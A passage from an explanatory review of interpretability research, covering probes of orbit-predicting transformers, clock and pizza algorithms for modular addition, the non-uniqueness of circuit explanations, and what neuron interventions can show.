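| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning also weakened the internal traces of speed and distance but left the trace of mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1, whereas the original training data covered a wide range of masses. This explanation fits the solar-system test, which has only one star, but it fits the formula test less well, because Vafa and colleagues used stars of different masses in that test.

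Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of a supernova, none of the networks predicted well, and a linear probe for energy had an error of about 140%. After full fine-tuning the error was 18%, probably because the network had learned to estimate energy during the fine-tuning itself.

The probe's success is still limited. When Internò and colleagues fitted a formula to its output, they got 1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on distance and the star's mass. In Newton's law the star's mass multiplies 1/r², so the formula has a correct component but the wrong structure. A probe also shows only that a quantity can be read from the activations, not that the network uses it to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that if several descriptions of the state can be read from the activations, a probe can't show which one the network relies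 on. The two results are compatible because the unchanged network can contain information about the force even if fine-tuning doesn't make good use of it.

### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the design choices that caused the failure, starting with the bins. The network begins training with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this roughly will have difficulty computing a distance, let alone 1/r².

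Liu and colleagues therefore used continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away, and they fixed this by adding noise to the inputs during training. They also varied the *context length*, the number of earlier positions the network can use, and probed for two kinds of quantity. The table gives the best R² in any layer.

| Context length | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
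|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a short context the network seems to work like Newton, and with a long one like Kepler. The short-context result makes sense from the equation of motion. For a small time step Δ, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ²·a(t),

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so a network that sees only two positions has to supply something close to the acceleration. (It could in principle work out the ellipse instead, since two positions and the time between them are enough when the star's mass is known.)

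The long-context, Keplerian networks forecast more accurately because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. They would therefore score higher than the Newtonian network on an extrapolation test that only ran the forecasts further into the future. For the Newtonian network to score higher, the test would have to change the physics, for example by adding a heavy second planet so that the orbits are no longer ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would do better in unfamiliar situations. Their own Newtonian network might not, because all their training orbits had the same central mass. A network can learn the force as a function of position around that star and still be wrong around a heavier one.

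Another option is to add physics to the training. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained planetary transformers to predict angular momentum as well as the next position. The forecasts improved, even though the angular-momentum output wasn't used to generate them. But across their experiments, a better readout of a physical quantity did not always make long-run motion more reliable. Results were more consistent when they built mechanics into the forecast itself. In models that take images of a pendulum as input, they replaced repeated prediction of image features with equations of motion derived from a learned energy function, so part of the mechanism was known by design. The typical error in the angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radian.

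### Two ways to add on a clock

Nobody can test every input in the orbit experiments, but an experimenter can do so with *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. If the numbers wrap around at p = 59, there are only 59² = 3,481 pairs to check. Two networks that get every pair right compute the same function, so any remaining difference must be in how they compute it or how confident they are.

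*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compares two such methods. Both place each number on a circle, as on a dial. The *clock* method adds the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 8 is at 240° and 6 at 180°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and that is the position of 2. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes, the network does the addition with a trigonometric identity, then rotates the result back by the angle of each possible answer c to calculate a score for it. The score is

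cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where a and b are the numbers to add and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. The correct answer scores highest.

The *pizza* method takes the midpoint of the two positions on the circle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7, and doubling that angle again gives 2. But the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are far apart, which weakens the signal. The score becomes

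|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

For opposite numbers on the dial, such as 8 and 2, the midpoint is the centre, so every answer scores zero. A second copy of the method with a different k can handle pairs that the first handles badly, and networks often run several imperfect copies in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention can switch it abruptly from one method to the other.

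An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish the clock and pizza methods because it checks only the final answers. The scores a network gives to each possible answer can provide evidence of which method it uses internally. In the clock formula, the score for an answer c depends only on a + b − c, while in the pizza formula it also depends on how far apart the inputs a and b are.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that the clock and pizza networks use different algorithms, arguing that both use versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any number from 0 to 14. Since 59 is prime, the networks can only approximate this. In one pizza network, a group of neurons with k = 15 responds in nearly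 the same way to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so its response roughly tracks the remainder after division by 4. Several groups together narrow the answer down to one number. The clock network has similar groups, so the two networks do the same thing at this level of description, although their individual operations differ.

### Whether inspection finds a unique mechanism

*Mechanistic interpretability* means working out a network's algorithm by examining its internal parts. It seems the obvious way to choose between mechanisms when several could explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this approach gives a unique answer, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

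The first network Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers searched for explanations in two directions.

One search for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, found 85 perfect ones. Listing every way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

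The other search started from two candidate algorithms, and the researchers looked for neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test the neurons, they set them to the values those neurons would have on a different input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checked whether the network and the algorithm produced the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network.

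As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further.

XOR has only four noise-free inputs, so there are few cases on which to test an explanation of it. Fewer explanations might fit a large network trained on a harder task. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but say that someone would have to show it. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

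*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition, since different levels of description can serve different purposes. This fits the clock and pizza algorithms well, but it is a weaker reply to Méloux and colleagues, who fixed the purpose and the level of description in advance and still found explanations that contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network, in which case several can be good enough.

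Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the network swaps two equally small explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rate them equally. It also argues that uniqueness matters most to people who believe a network really implements one particular algorithm, because without it they can't determine from the evidence which algorithm that is.

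Experiments on language models suggest that some of the multiplicity is harmless. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, such as continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D. They ran an automatic circuit search on inputs made of rarer or more common tokens and found 75 circuits with different connections. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common inputs also worked. They conclude that the circuits are different samples of one computation. Their method could detect real differences, since it found two separate mechanisms in small transformers that they had trained to follow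 two separate rules.

By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It varied seven choices in the analysis, while Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs, which may explain the different results. In either case, different wiring is not enough to show that two circuits use different mechanisms, so researchers have to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

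### What interventions add

A probe finds correlations between activations and some quantity. An intervention changes the activations and measures how the output responds, so it can show that a component affects the output. What else it can show depends on how the activations are changed.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about a particular country. The zeroing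 result alone could have suggested that they stored something about the capital.

Yavuz then used two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer (France in this example) in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference on their own. Showing that a group of neurons is sufficient therefore doesn't show that it is the only sufficient group, or that every neuron in it is necessary.

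The parentheses experiment shows the opposite case, in which a pattern inside a model predicts how it will extrapolate without causing it to do so. In some of those transformers, *attention heads*, the parts that select which symbols to draw on, distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Li and colleagues could see this pattern on ordinary training strings, and models that had it usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, so they could predict how a model would extrapolate without testing it outside the training data. But when they disabled the heads, some types turned out to have been working against the nesting rule.

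Disabling a head also had only weakly correlated effects on the training strings and the unfamiliar strings. An intervention tested on familiar inputs can therefore identify the parts of a model that matter for those inputs but miss the parts that determine how it extrapolates.
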